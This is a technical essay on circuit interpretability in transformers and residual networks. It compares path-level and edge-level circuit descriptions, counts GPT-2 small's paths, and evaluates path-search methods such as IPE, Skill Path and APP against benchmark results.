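Some researchers hold that causal claims should be about interventions someone could carry out, a principle often summed up as "no causation without manipulation". *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes Pearl's formula for natural effects as a departure from this principle. It also reports a reconciliation by Robins and Richardson, who imagine that the treatment has two parts, one with no direct effect on the mediator and the other with no direct effect on the outcome. Changing only one part is then an ordinary intervention. Giving people nicotine-free cigarettes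 would be an example if smoking affected heart disease only through nicotine.

The other side considers changes to paths meaningful in themselves. Pearl points out that a manufacturer who removes a drug's headache side effect disables the path from the drug to the headache. This doesn't set patients' headaches to zero, since headaches also have other causes. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, go further and define a path intervention as a change to the information that edges transmit.

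Gong and Zhu's effect is identifiable even with a recanting witness, but only because it is a different quantity. They redraw the random influences for the altered path, which in the two populations amounts to combining one person's untreated A with another person's treated A. If nobody actually receives the treatment, the probability that Y is 1 is then 8/9 in both populations, instead of 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second. A network without randomness has nothing to redraw, so for a single path their definition gives the path-patched output.

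A tester can carry out a path intervention on a network by copying a component and connecting each copy to different recipients. This meets the demand for a possible manipulation, but the result is the output of a rewired network. The reconciliation by Robins and Richardson suggests checking whether the component's output has separate parts for its different recipients. In the earlier example, M passes on a pair of numbers, one for each recipient, so giving M two values means changing one number and not the other. The result then describes a separation that already exists in the model. If both recipients read the whole output, the test shows how they would respond to a combination of signals that the model may never produce.

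This doubt applies to edge subgraphs as well as path sets. A subgraph that keeps A → M and cuts A → Y also needs two values of A, as does the simplest nested quantity, Y(a, M(a′)).

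## How many paths does a residual network have, and must they be listed?

GPT-2 small's direct-edge graph has 11,611 edges and almost 10¹⁷ paths, so researchers can test every edge but could never list every path. They don't always need to, because in a linear network they can add up the contributions of all paths by going through the components once, in order. Gradients give the same kind of total for a linear approximation of a nonlinear network. Neither total shows which paths it came from.

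### Counting paths and edges

In a residual network with n blocks, each block adds its output to its own input, so yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). At every block, a path goes either through fᵢ or around it. These n choices are independent, so the network has 2ⁿ paths. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) label each path with a string of n zeros and ones, whose ith digit is one if the path goes through fᵢ.

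A transformer layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block. A path can go around the attention block or through any one of its H heads, which makes 1 + H options, and it can go through or around the MLP. With L layers, and ignoring token positions, the number of paths is

(2(1 + H))ᴸ

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths. If the query, key and value inputs are counted separately, each head can be entered in three ways and each attention block has 37 options, which gives 74¹² ≈ 2.7 × 10²² paths. A computer that listed a billion paths per second would need about three years for the smaller number and more than 850,000 years for the larger.

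There are far fewer edges than paths because each edge joins only two nodes. Of the 32,491 edges counted earlier for separate inputs, 31,320 lead into heads. With one input per head, only a third as many do, or 10,440. Adding the 1,014 edges into MLP layers and the 157 into the logits gives 11,611. Separating the inputs almost triples the number of edges but multiplies the number of paths by more than 280,000.

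Both counts grow if we give every component a separate node at each of T tokens and study the logits at the last token. A head can read from its own token and all earlier ones, which gives T(T + 1)/2 pairs of positions. With 15 tokens, there are 120 pairs and 10,440 × 120 + 1,014 × 15 + 157 = 1,268,167 edges. Some of these edges lie on no complete path, since a last-layer head at an earlier token can't affect the last token's logits.

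The number of paths grows faster, because a path can change position at every head it passes through. In a text of T tokens, a path through k heads can visit the positions in C(T + k − 1, k) ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Even with two tokens, there are 12 times as many paths as there are when positions are ignored.

| Graph of GPT-2 small | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
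| One input per head | 11,611 | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 | 2.7 × 10²² |
| One input per head, 15 separate token positions | 1,268,167 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

### Most paths are long, but they may carry little

In the graph with one input per head, one path goes straight from the embedding to the logits, and 156 go through a single component (144 heads and 12 MLP layers). The 156 components form 12,090 pairs. In 792 of these, both components are heads in the same layer, so neither can take input from the other, which leaves 11,298 paths through two components. In general, the number of paths through k components is the coefficient of xᵏ in ((1 + 12x)(1 + x))¹², which is 503,932 for k = 3.

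The longest paths go through 24 components, and the average path goes through 17. About 93% go through 14 to 20. Most paths are long because there are twelve ways through each attention block and only one way around it. If we drew each attention block as a single node, the same model would have only 2²⁴ paths, about 17 million, and the average path would go through 12 nodes. So the average length partly depends on how researchers divide the model into components.

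Long paths can also be numerous without mattering much. If every component multiplies the sum it reads by the same number g, a path through k components contributes gᵏ times the original signal.

| Components on the path | Number of paths | Total contribution, g = 0.01 | Total contribution, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 156 | 1.56 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 11,298 | 1.13 | 113 |
| 3 | 503,932 | 0.50 | 504 |
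| 4 or more | about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.20 | 39,711 |

The half a million paths through at most three components carry 96% of the total when g = 0.01, but less than 2% when g = 0.1. The number of paths of each length is the same in both cases, so only measurements on a trained model can show whether short paths dominate.

### Adding up all paths at once

In a linear network, the contribution of a path is the product of the weights on its edges. Let A be the weighted adjacency matrix, in which the entry in row v and column u is the weight of the edge u → v, or zero if there is no such edge. The same entry of A² is the sum of the products over all routes from u to v with two edges, A³ does the same for three edges, and so on. The graph has no cycles, so beyond the length of its longest route all powers of A are zero. The sum over routes of every length is therefore finite, and it equals a matrix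 inverse:

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

To see why, multiply the left side by I − A. Every term except I cancels.

Take the network with three components from earlier, in which each component reads the input and all earlier outputs. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ multiply what they read by 2, 3 and 5. Each edge into a component then has that component's multiplier as its weight, and each edge into the output Y has weight 1. For the eight paths from x to Y, the powers of A give:

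| Power | Components on the path | Sum over paths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| A² | 1 | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| A³ | 2 | 2·3 + 2·5 + 3·5 = 31 |
| A⁴ | 3 | 2·3·5 = 30 |
| Total | | 72 |

The full inverse contains the total for every pair of nodes:

| To \ From | x | f₀ | f₁ | f₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₀ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 60 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
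| Y | 72 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Running the network on x = 1 produces the first column. f₀ outputs 2, f₁ outputs 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, f₂ outputs 5 × (1 + 2 + 9) = 60, and Y is 1 + 2 + 9 + 60 = 72. An ordinary run therefore adds up all the paths using one multiplication per edge. In GPT-2 small's graph, that would take 11,611 multiplications instead of 10¹⁷ products. If the edges carry vectors, the weights are matrices, but the calculation has the same form.

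The inverse can also give the total for all paths that use a particular edge. For f₀ → f₁, we multiply the total from x to f₀, the edge's weight, and the total from f₁ to Y, which gives 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. Like other edge scores, this total doesn't separate the 30 contributed by x → f₀ → f₁ → f₂ → Y from the 6 contributed by x → f₀ → f₁ → Y.

Setting the weights of removed edges to zero restricts the sum to the paths in the remaining edge subgraph. This works for any set of paths that an edge subgraph can represent. For other sets, we first have to copy the shared components, as in the edge-subgraph test.

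### Gradients add up paths in a linear approximation

A nonlinear network has no fixed edge weights, but at any given input each function has a local derivative, which says how much its output changes per small change in its input. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives along each path and adds the products. For the two-function network G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, this gives

G′(x) = 1 + f₀′ + f₁′ + f₁′f₀′

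with one term for each of the four paths. Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z² again, and let the input be 1. The derivatives are 2 and 6, and the gradient is 1 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 21.

Backpropagation gets this result without computing the four products separately. It starts at the output with the value 1. At the sum f₀(x) + x, it adds the direct route and the route through f₁, which gives 1 + 6 = 7. At the input, it multiplies this 7 by the sum of the routes around and through f₀, which gives 7 × (1 + 2) = 21. It also produces the totals from intermediate points to the output, so Syed and colleagues could score every edge from one backward pass.

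The gradient describes small changes. If we change the input from 1 to 2, its estimates differ from the measured effects:

| What receives the new input | Gradient estimate | Measured change in output |
|---|---|---|
| x → Y | 1 | 1 |
| x → f₀ → Y | 2 | 2 |
| x → f₁ → Y | 6 | 7 |
| x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | 12 | 16 |
| All four paths | 21 | 30 |

The gradient estimates are always additive, but here their total is 9 too low. The measured effects of the four separate paths add up to 26, 4 less than their combined effect, because two of the signals interact at f₁.

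For the same reason, the output itself does not split into four path contributions. When the input is 1, f₁ outputs (1 + 2)² = 1 + 4 + 4. The 1 comes from the direct signal, the first 4 from the signal through f₀, and the second 4 from both together. A reader commenting on *The residual expansion*, a LessWrong post about path sums in transformers, objected to its formula on these grounds. According to *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), the output of a nonlinear residual network splits into the input plus one term per block, so the number of terms grows linearly with depth, while the exponential expansion holds for linear networks and for gradients.

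Attribution graphs, which interpretability researchers introduced in 2025, avoid this problem by making the model linear for one prompt. Their nodes are learned features that stand in for the MLP layers' computation. The researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, so each feature has a linear effect on the features that read from it.

They use the matrix sum to shrink these graphs. They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total weight of all edges into the same node. They then use the resulting matrix A to compute (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which gives every node's influence on the output along all paths. This lets them remove nodes with little influence without listing any paths.

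Taking absolute values can make a feature look influential even when its positive and negative routes cancel. Fixing the attention patterns also removes every path through a query or key. In the "I missed you so bad" example, the graph would include the route that copies "bad", but not the route by which the preceding "so" helps the induction head attend to it.

### Short paths in image networks

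The best-known evidence that short paths dominate comes from Veit and colleagues, who studied image-classifying residual networks in 2016. They trained their main network, which had 110 layers in 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. More than 95% of its 2⁵⁴ paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

To measure how much of the gradient reaches the input through paths of length k, the researchers ran a batch of images through the trained network and chose k blocks at random. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the functions of those k blocks and only through the skip connections of the others. They took 1,000 measurements for each length. The size of the gradient at the input fell roughly exponentially with k. They then multiplied the average size for each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to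 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

This total is an upper limit on the size of the combined gradient, since gradients from different paths can point in different directions and partly cancel. The researchers also tested their conclusion by training a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so that no path in training was longer than 23 blocks and the average was 11.5. It made errors on 5.96% of test images, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training therefore didn't need the long paths, although they may still affect the output of a network that has them.

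Deleting blocks after training gave further evidence. Removing a block leaves only the skip connection around it, which halves the number of paths. Removing any single block hardly changed the error, unless that block reduced the image's resolution. By contrast, removing any layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose gradually as its blocks were shuffled further out of order.

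When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of the 54 blocks, the error was around 20%, and about one path in a thousand remained (the paper gives a millionth, but 2⁴⁴/2⁵⁴ is about a thousandth). They explain that deletion mostly removes long paths. If d of n blocks are deleted, the share of paths through x blocks that survives is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x). With ten blocks deleted, 34% of the five-block paths survive, but only 1.5% of the 17-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. So even among paths of the lengths that carried most of the gradient, most were gone.

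Veit and colleagues compare a residual network to an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. *On residual network depth* (2025) calls this analogy inexact because the paths share parameters. Each block's function lies on half of all paths, so changing the function changes that half at once, whereas one member of an ordinary ensemble can change without affecting the rest.

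A follow-up, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), tested how much depth was necessary by putting several functions side by side in each block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Two 110-layer networks with about the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%. On this task, short paths could replace very long ones, but making the network even shallower increased the error. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37%.

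### How far does this carry over to language models?

Circuit researchers have adopted the idea that short paths dominate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite the 2016 paper when they write that a small set of relatively shallow paths often contributes most of the effect. Brunello and colleagues base their search on the observation that longer paths tend to have less influence. But the 2016 paper measured gradients in image classifiers, and a path with a small gradient can still matter to a particular behaviour.

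Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length matter in a small language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They first ran the model normally and saved its attention patterns, which they reused in every later run. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so only the direct path from the embedding reached the logits. In the third run, they added the saved outputs to the residual stream, so the logits also included the paths through one head. A fourth run added the paths through two heads. The number of runs grows with the length of the longest path, not with the number of paths.

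The direct path lowered the loss by about 1.8 nats compared with giving every token the same probability (a nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms). Paths through one head lowered it by a further 5.2 nats, and paths through two heads by only 0.3 more. The researchers concluded that they could ignore the two-head paths in this model.

This result covers only the paths through which heads pass on values, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Every run used the full model's attention patterns, so an induction head counts as a one-head path here even though its key depends on an earlier head. The researchers later corrected a software error in a diagram of how strongly the heads were connected, and the new version showed more connections, including some to two of the induction heads from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

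They also expected paths through several heads to matter more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Among the paths that skip every MLP layer, 9,504 go through exactly two heads and 380,160 go through exactly three.

In theory, long paths through attention alone should be weak. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) shows that attention without skip connections or MLP layers makes the vectors at different tokens more alike as depth increases, so such a path loses differences between tokens that the model needs. One hypothesis in the paper is that models made up overwhelmingly of long paths are less efficient, with GPT-3 as the most extreme case. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so its average path, ignoring MLP layers, goes through a head in 95 of the layers. This average again counts every path equally, however little it contributes.

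More recent studies of large models have measured layers instead of paths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compares the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream in models such as Llama 3.1. The ratio is steady in the first half of the network and drops sharply around the middle. The residual stream grows as components add to it, which makes its direction harder for later layers to change. On multi-step reasoning problems, the researchers found no evidence that the models used their extra depth to combine more intermediate results.

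A path's length is the number of components it passes through, so weak late layers do not by themselves show that long paths are weak. A path through ten components in the first half of the network is longer than a path through one late head. Many layers in the first half also tend to erase part of what is already in the residual stream, so some path contributions subtract from others.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers make similar estimates whose errors average out. If n estimates have independent errors of the same size, their average has a mean squared error n times smaller than that of a single estimate. This resembles the ensemble behaviour of image networks, since many alternative short paths could carry versions of the same estimate.

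But averaging doesn't make all the layers interchangeable. When the researchers traced how hidden states affect a model's completion of factual statements, they found two groups of layers with different functions, and they suggest that averaging happens within each group. A path that produces the fact may therefore need a component from each group, in the right order, even if many components in a group would work.

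## How can the important paths be found?

GPT-2 small has far too many paths to test one by one, so any search has to discard most of them without measuring them. Isolating Path Effects (IPE), the method of Brunello and colleagues, builds paths backwards from the logits and drops a partial path when its effect is too small. Skill Path, published in 2026, prunes the network to a subgraph, then looks for paths that recur in the subgraphs of many texts. Accelerated Path Patching reduces the computation an older search needs, but it returns attention heads instead of paths.

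### Measuring a single path

To measure the path a → b → c → logits, IPE first runs the model normally and stores what each component reads. It then works out how a change at a would alter the message that each component passes to the next:

Δm_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δm_b = f_b(x_b + Δm_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δm_c = f_c(x_c + Δm_b) − f_c(x_c)

Here x_a, x_b and x_c are the components' ordinary inputs, and x′_a is the input to a on the counterfactual text. IPE adds the last change to the final residual stream and computes new logits. To remove the path instead of replacing its signal, IPE starts with Δm_a = −f_a(x_a).

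This example follows the path x → f₀ → f₁ → Y in the two-function network with f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(z) = z², r = 1 and c = 2. The input changes by 1, so the output of f₀ rises by 2, from 2 to 4. The input to f₁ then rises from 3 to 5, so the output of f₁ rises by 25 − 9 = 16, and the final output rises from 12 to 28. Removing the path instead changes the messages by −1, −2 and −8, which lowers the final output from 12 to 4.

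The calculation reruns only the components on the path, so it is much cheaper than running the whole model again.

Edge patching and the sender-to-receiver test affect a set of paths with shared edges, so they can't isolate a single path. In the sender-to-receiver test, the receiver's altered output goes on to every later component that reads it. The path-set test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can isolate a single path, and it also gives 28 if it treats x → f₀ → f₁ → Y as the only unimportant path. Brunello and colleagues write that existing path-patching and edge-patching techniques can't do this, but they acknowledge that the 2023 notion of path patching agrees with their definition of a path's contribution, and add that it came without an automated search. They therefore contribute an efficient way to compute a single path's effect, and the search built on it.

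### Searching backwards from the logits

The search starts at the logits and considers every component that writes to them. Each component gives a partial path, such as f₁ → Y. To score a partial path, IPE replaces the component's output with its output on the counterfactual text, but only along that path. If the score reaches the threshold, the search extends the path by one component. A path is complete when it reaches the embedding.

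With a threshold of 5, the search in the two-function network goes as follows:

| Path or partial path | Change in output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| x → Y | 1 | discard |
| f₀ → Y | 2 | discard |
| f₁ → Y | 27 | extend |
| x → f₁ → Y | 7 | keep as complete |
| f₀ → f₁ → Y | 16 | extend |
| x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | 16 | keep as complete |

The search never measures x → f₀ → Y because it has already discarded f₀ → Y. In a large model, one such decision can eliminate an enormous number of paths.

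The researchers usually limit paths to as many edges as the model has layers. This would exclude most paths in GPT-2 small, where the average path goes through 17 components, but they report that the threshold typically stops the search well before paths reach that length.

They also tried searching forwards from the embedding, which would let them reuse the messages already computed for the beginning of a path. But to score an unfinished path exactly, they would have had to run the rest of the model. Their gradient estimates of the score were poor in the lowest layers, where a forward search makes its first choices. In limited tests, extending the best partial path first, or keeping a fixed number of paths at each depth, worked about as well as the threshold.

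### When effects cancel

The search assumes that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends. This can fail because a partial path's score combines the contributions of all its completions, some of which may have opposite signs.

Suppose A outputs 5x, B outputs −5x, and v adds the two and sends the sum to the output. With r = 1 and c = 0, the path through A contributes 5 and the path through B contributes −5. v outputs 0 on both inputs, so v → Y scores zero and the search discards both paths. Any positive threshold excludes a score of zero, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. If B outputs −3x instead, v → Y scores 2, and a search with a threshold of 4 misses the path through A, which contributes 5.

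How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. If the goal is a path set that reproduces the output, leaving out both members of an exactly cancelling pair doesn't change the output on these inputs. In a linear network, discarding a partial path changes the output by exactly the path's net score, although many small changes can add up. But if the goal is to find every path with a strong effect, the search misses both paths in the pair.

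Interactions can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a component outputs 1 whenever it receives at least one of two signals, and both are present. Replacing its output changes the result by 1, but replacing either signal alone changes nothing. The search extends the partial path and then discards both completions, so it finds no path for an effect it has already detected.

The search relies on longer paths tending to have less influence. This gives us reason to expect most completions to be weak, but some could still be strong and cancel each other out.

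We can use a safer rule in a linear network. We replace every edge weight with its absolute value and use the matrix sum from the previous section to add up all the routes from the input to the start of the partial path. We then multiply this total by the absolute weights along the partial path. The result is at least as large as the effect of any single completion. For v → Y it is 5 + 5 = 10, so a search with a threshold of 4 would continue and find both paths. However, the search also extends many partial paths that have no strong completion. In a nonlinear network, this rule would be only approximate with gradient-based weights.

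### How much of the known circuit does IPE recover?

For the counterfactual version, the researchers score a path by its effect on the probabilities of two answers:

IE = ½ · [(P*(t′) − P(t′)) / P(t′) + (P(t) − P*(t)) / P*(t)]

Here t is the original answer, t′ is the counterfactual answer, and the asterisk marks probabilities after the change. If P(t) falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and P(t′) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the score is 1. Because the score uses relative changes in probability, a rise in P(t′) from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would count just as much.

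With a threshold of 10⁻⁴ on this score, IPE found 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand. The threshold is very low, since a path passes if the two relative changes average at least 0.01%. The percentages also measure only how much of the known circuit IPE found, so a search that kept the entire model would score 100% on both.

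Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure for edges to the large number of possible edges. This makes false positives more likely, but it doesn't by itself explain why a search misses edges that matter. The search may miss an edge because the edge's effect is spread over many paths that each fall below the threshold. Another possible reason is that Wang and colleagues let MLP layers recompute between sender and receiver, so some of their edges may correspond to routes through an MLP layer, which IPE would record as different edges.

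As the threshold falls, the number of paths grows exponentially, and each additional edge requires more paths. The researchers therefore consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. Removing paths found somewhat different nodes than replacing their signals did, and together the two interventions found every node in the known circuit.

### Testing a path search on edges

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It tests a series of circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserves:

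f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full model, ∅ is the model with every component replaced, and m is the difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers. Two metrics summarise f over all circuit sizes, where k is the share of edges kept:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, is higher when the circuits support the right answer more strongly. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits harmful components can outperform the model.
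- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, is zero if every circuit matches the full model.

The benchmark approximates both integrals with straight lines between ten circuit sizes. Circuits with more than a fifth of all edges account for 80% of the range, so small circuits have little effect on the score. The last circuit is the full model, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 50% would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same as random edge scores get on GPT-2 small.

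Brunello and colleagues converted their paths to summed edge scores because the benchmark accepts only edges or nodes. Even when the search finds every path, an edge's sum can differ from the effect of cutting the edge, because the effects of separate paths aren't always additive.

The table compares IPE with methods that score edges directly. Exact edge patching cuts one edge at a time, EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient methods described earlier, and the learned mask is trained on many edges together. The combined method averages the scores of three gradient methods and a trained mask. Its results come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the report on the competition IPE entered.

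| Method | Names, GPT-2 small: CPR / CMD | Names, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |
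| Combined method | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual signal | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The counterfactual version of IPE is among the best methods on GPT-2 small, but only a little better than random on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges, because Qwen-2.5 has more layers and their search kept returning to the same edges on different paths.

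Exact edge patching also had a high CMD on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and it tests edges independently although the benchmark replaces many at once. The second explanation could also apply to IPE, which tests paths independently. The learned mask evaluates many edges together, but it isn't the best method overall either.

A CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02 can't describe the same series of circuits, because if f averages 2.24, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.24. The two scores probably come from ranking the edges once by signed score and once by absolute score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for a related reason. A method that correctly identifies harmful components gives them high absolute scores and includes them early, which lowers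 f and makes CMD worse.

The benchmark never tests the paths as a path set, so neither the good result on GPT-2 small nor the poor one on Qwen-2.5 shows how well the paths themselves explain the model.

### Paths that recur across texts

*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the paths behind three general skills in GPT-2 small: passing on information from the previous token, induction, and in-context learning, where the model follows the pattern of examples in its prompt.

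They begin by splitting up the MLP layers. Within a layer, the MLP reads the layer's input X plus the output of attention, and they write its output as

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + Cps(X)

where the compensation term Cps(X) is whatever the other two terms leave out. If the MLP squared its input and received 1 from X and 2 from attention, the output of 9 would split into 4, 1 and a compensation term of 4. Splitting attention into heads requires a second compensation term. In GPT-2 small, each layer becomes 29 terms: the unchanged input, twelve heads, the MLP applied to the input, the MLP applied to each head's output, two compensation terms and a bias.

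These terms add up exactly to the layer's output because the compensation terms make up any difference. But the paths don't go through the compensation terms, so no path includes the part of the output that depends on several signals together.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph fully linear and conclude that removing one path leaves components outside it unaffected. However, they separate only the sources within a single layer. X is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, and mlp(X) processes that sum as a whole, so signals from two earlier layers can still interact there. Normalisation is another difficulty because it rescales each head's output separately before the MLP, so even a weak output enters at full size. The separate terms may therefore be quite different from anything the MLP computes in an ordinary run.

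The researchers then prune this graph with ACDC, producing one subgraph for every ten texts. They do this for the original texts and for two altered versions. For the induction example "Generate a question with a", which the model continues with "question", one altered version ends in "the" and the other is only the last token, "a". The first altered version is meant to show what the model does when the skill isn't needed, and the second what it predicts from the last token alone.

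A path's score is the share of samples in which it appears in the original text's subgraph but in neither of the other two. If a path appears for 80 of 100 original texts, but also appears for an altered version of 10 of them, it scores 0.7. Chen and colleagues found that a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best. Their paths can begin and end at components in the middle of the network, unlike the complete paths that IPE returns.

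### Does frequency measure a path's effect?

A path appears in a subgraph whenever all its edges do, so the score has the same problem with spliced paths. In the earlier network where M passes on a pair of numbers, the path A–M–D would appear in every subgraph, even though A's signal never reaches D. If the altered texts switched off the whole circuit, this path would get the highest possible score, as would the paths that do carry a signal.

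A path that matters can also score zero. If ACDC always tries removing the five voters in the earlier majority vote in the same order, it drops the same two every time, so paths through those two score zero. A path that the model uses for several skills can also score zero, since it may appear for the altered texts too. A high score is little evidence of a large effect, because a path whose edges barely pass ACDC's threshold on every text scores as high as a much stronger one.

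Chen and colleagues do test the paths by removing them. They took 500 texts from each of six datasets and measured how often the pruned model still produced the original next token:

| Paths removed | Original token retained, range over datasets |
|---|---|
| 50 random paths | 46–62% |
| 500 random paths | 18–30% |
| The paths of one skill (325 to 622 paths) | 0–8% |

The selected paths matter more to the output than random ones. For example, removing the 325 previous-token paths did more damage than removing 500 random paths. But the results don't show that each set belongs to a particular skill. Removing any skill's paths destroyed performance on all six datasets, and the tests included no dataset on which the model should have performed well without them. Removing random paths that appear in the subgraphs as often as the selected ones would have been a useful control.

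It is also unclear how the researchers obtained these numbers. An earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), describes a different pruning procedure, which set edges to zero and restored any whose removal changed the most likely next token. Yet all 54 accuracies in its removal table, and the numbers of paths removed, are identical to those in the 2026 version.

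Chen and colleagues say that skill paths can't fully reproduce the model's output because they leave out predictions from the last token and from other skills. They therefore don't use the usual sufficiency tests, so their evidence shows that the paths are necessary but not that they are sufficient.

Their main conclusion is that complex skills build on simpler ones. They report an overlap of 0.74 between induction and the previous-token skill, compared with 0.05 to 0.19 for circuits from five pruning methods without the path selection. By their definition, this means 74% of the edges in the induction graph also appear in the previous-token graph. To show that induction *contains* the previous-token skill, they would need the reverse figure, the share of previous-token edges that appear in the induction graph.

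### Pruning heads before testing them

*APP* speeds up the backward search of Wang and colleagues by first using two quick scores to remove heads that are unlikely to matter. One score combines the size of a head's weights with its activity, and the other replaces the activity with the difference in activity between the original and altered texts. The second score favours heads that respond to the change, but it misses heads that are necessary yet behave the same on both texts. *APP* therefore keeps any head selected by either score, then runs an automated version of the sender-to-receiver test on the remaining heads.

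The first step removes 56% of the heads on average. In tests on four models and five tasks, the whole procedure took 59.63% to 93.27% less time than the full search and needed 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations. The saving can exceed 56% because each receiver has fewer possible senders, and fewer heads become receivers in later rounds.

The resulting circuits preserved 70.42% of the model's performance on average, compared with a reported 76.00% for the full search. But the full search's individual results in the same table average 74.6%, so the difference may be slightly smaller than reported.

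The faster search found many of the same heads, but by no means all of them:

| Task | Heads of the full search's circuit also found | Heads found that were in that circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 66.06% | 86.38% |
| Later year | 78.23% | 56.11% |
| Gendered pronouns | 51.56% | 65.24% |
| Induction | 62.43% | 69.07% |
| Python documentation | 60.71% | 82.89% |

The faster search can omit some of the full search's heads without making the circuit worse. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 large, it kept only 23 of the full search's 73 heads and added none, but its circuit preserved 79.65% of the model's performance, compared with 73.94% for the full search's circuit. The full search had evidently included heads that this task didn't need. However, if the first step of the faster search wrongly removes a head, the search can't restore it later.

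*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) had already used the idea of pruning first. It removed whole components while performance stayed above a chosen level, such as 80%, and then tested the connections between the remaining ones. Both searches identify components or edges, so a researcher who wants a set of paths still has to work out which combinations carry a signal. *APP* also leaves out MLP layers, so its circuits can't show which paths pass through them.

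### Other searches from 2026

Other methods published in 2026 also trace how information reaches the output, but they select connections one by one. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studies a transformer that produces two-digit answers. Its search starts at the two output digits and blocks attention from one earlier token position at a time, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. If accuracy falls enough, the search keeps that connection and looks for what feeds into the earlier position. The researchers then block all the other connections together to check that the circuit still works. They describe the circuit as sufficient but not necessarily minimal or unique.

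That final check is stronger than testing each connection alone, but it still tests an edge subgraph, which may include spliced paths. *Circuit Fingerprints* also reports its results as circuits, whose CPR and CMD scores are comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

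## When should a circuit be stated as paths, and when as edges?

Edges are enough for a claim about which components pass information to each other. A claim about where a particular signal goes usually needs paths if the signal passes through a component with several uses.

### Claims that edges can support

Edges suit a first search of a large model, before anyone knows which paths to propose. Gradient methods can score every edge from a few runs, which narrows down the components worth studying. For a coarser start, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by how much the output changed when each head carried the counterfactual signal, then added heads to the hypothesis in that order. On their number-continuation prompts, two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the loss and eight recovered 98.0%. They offer this ranking as a quick hypothesis to refine, and expect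 more advanced searches to do better.

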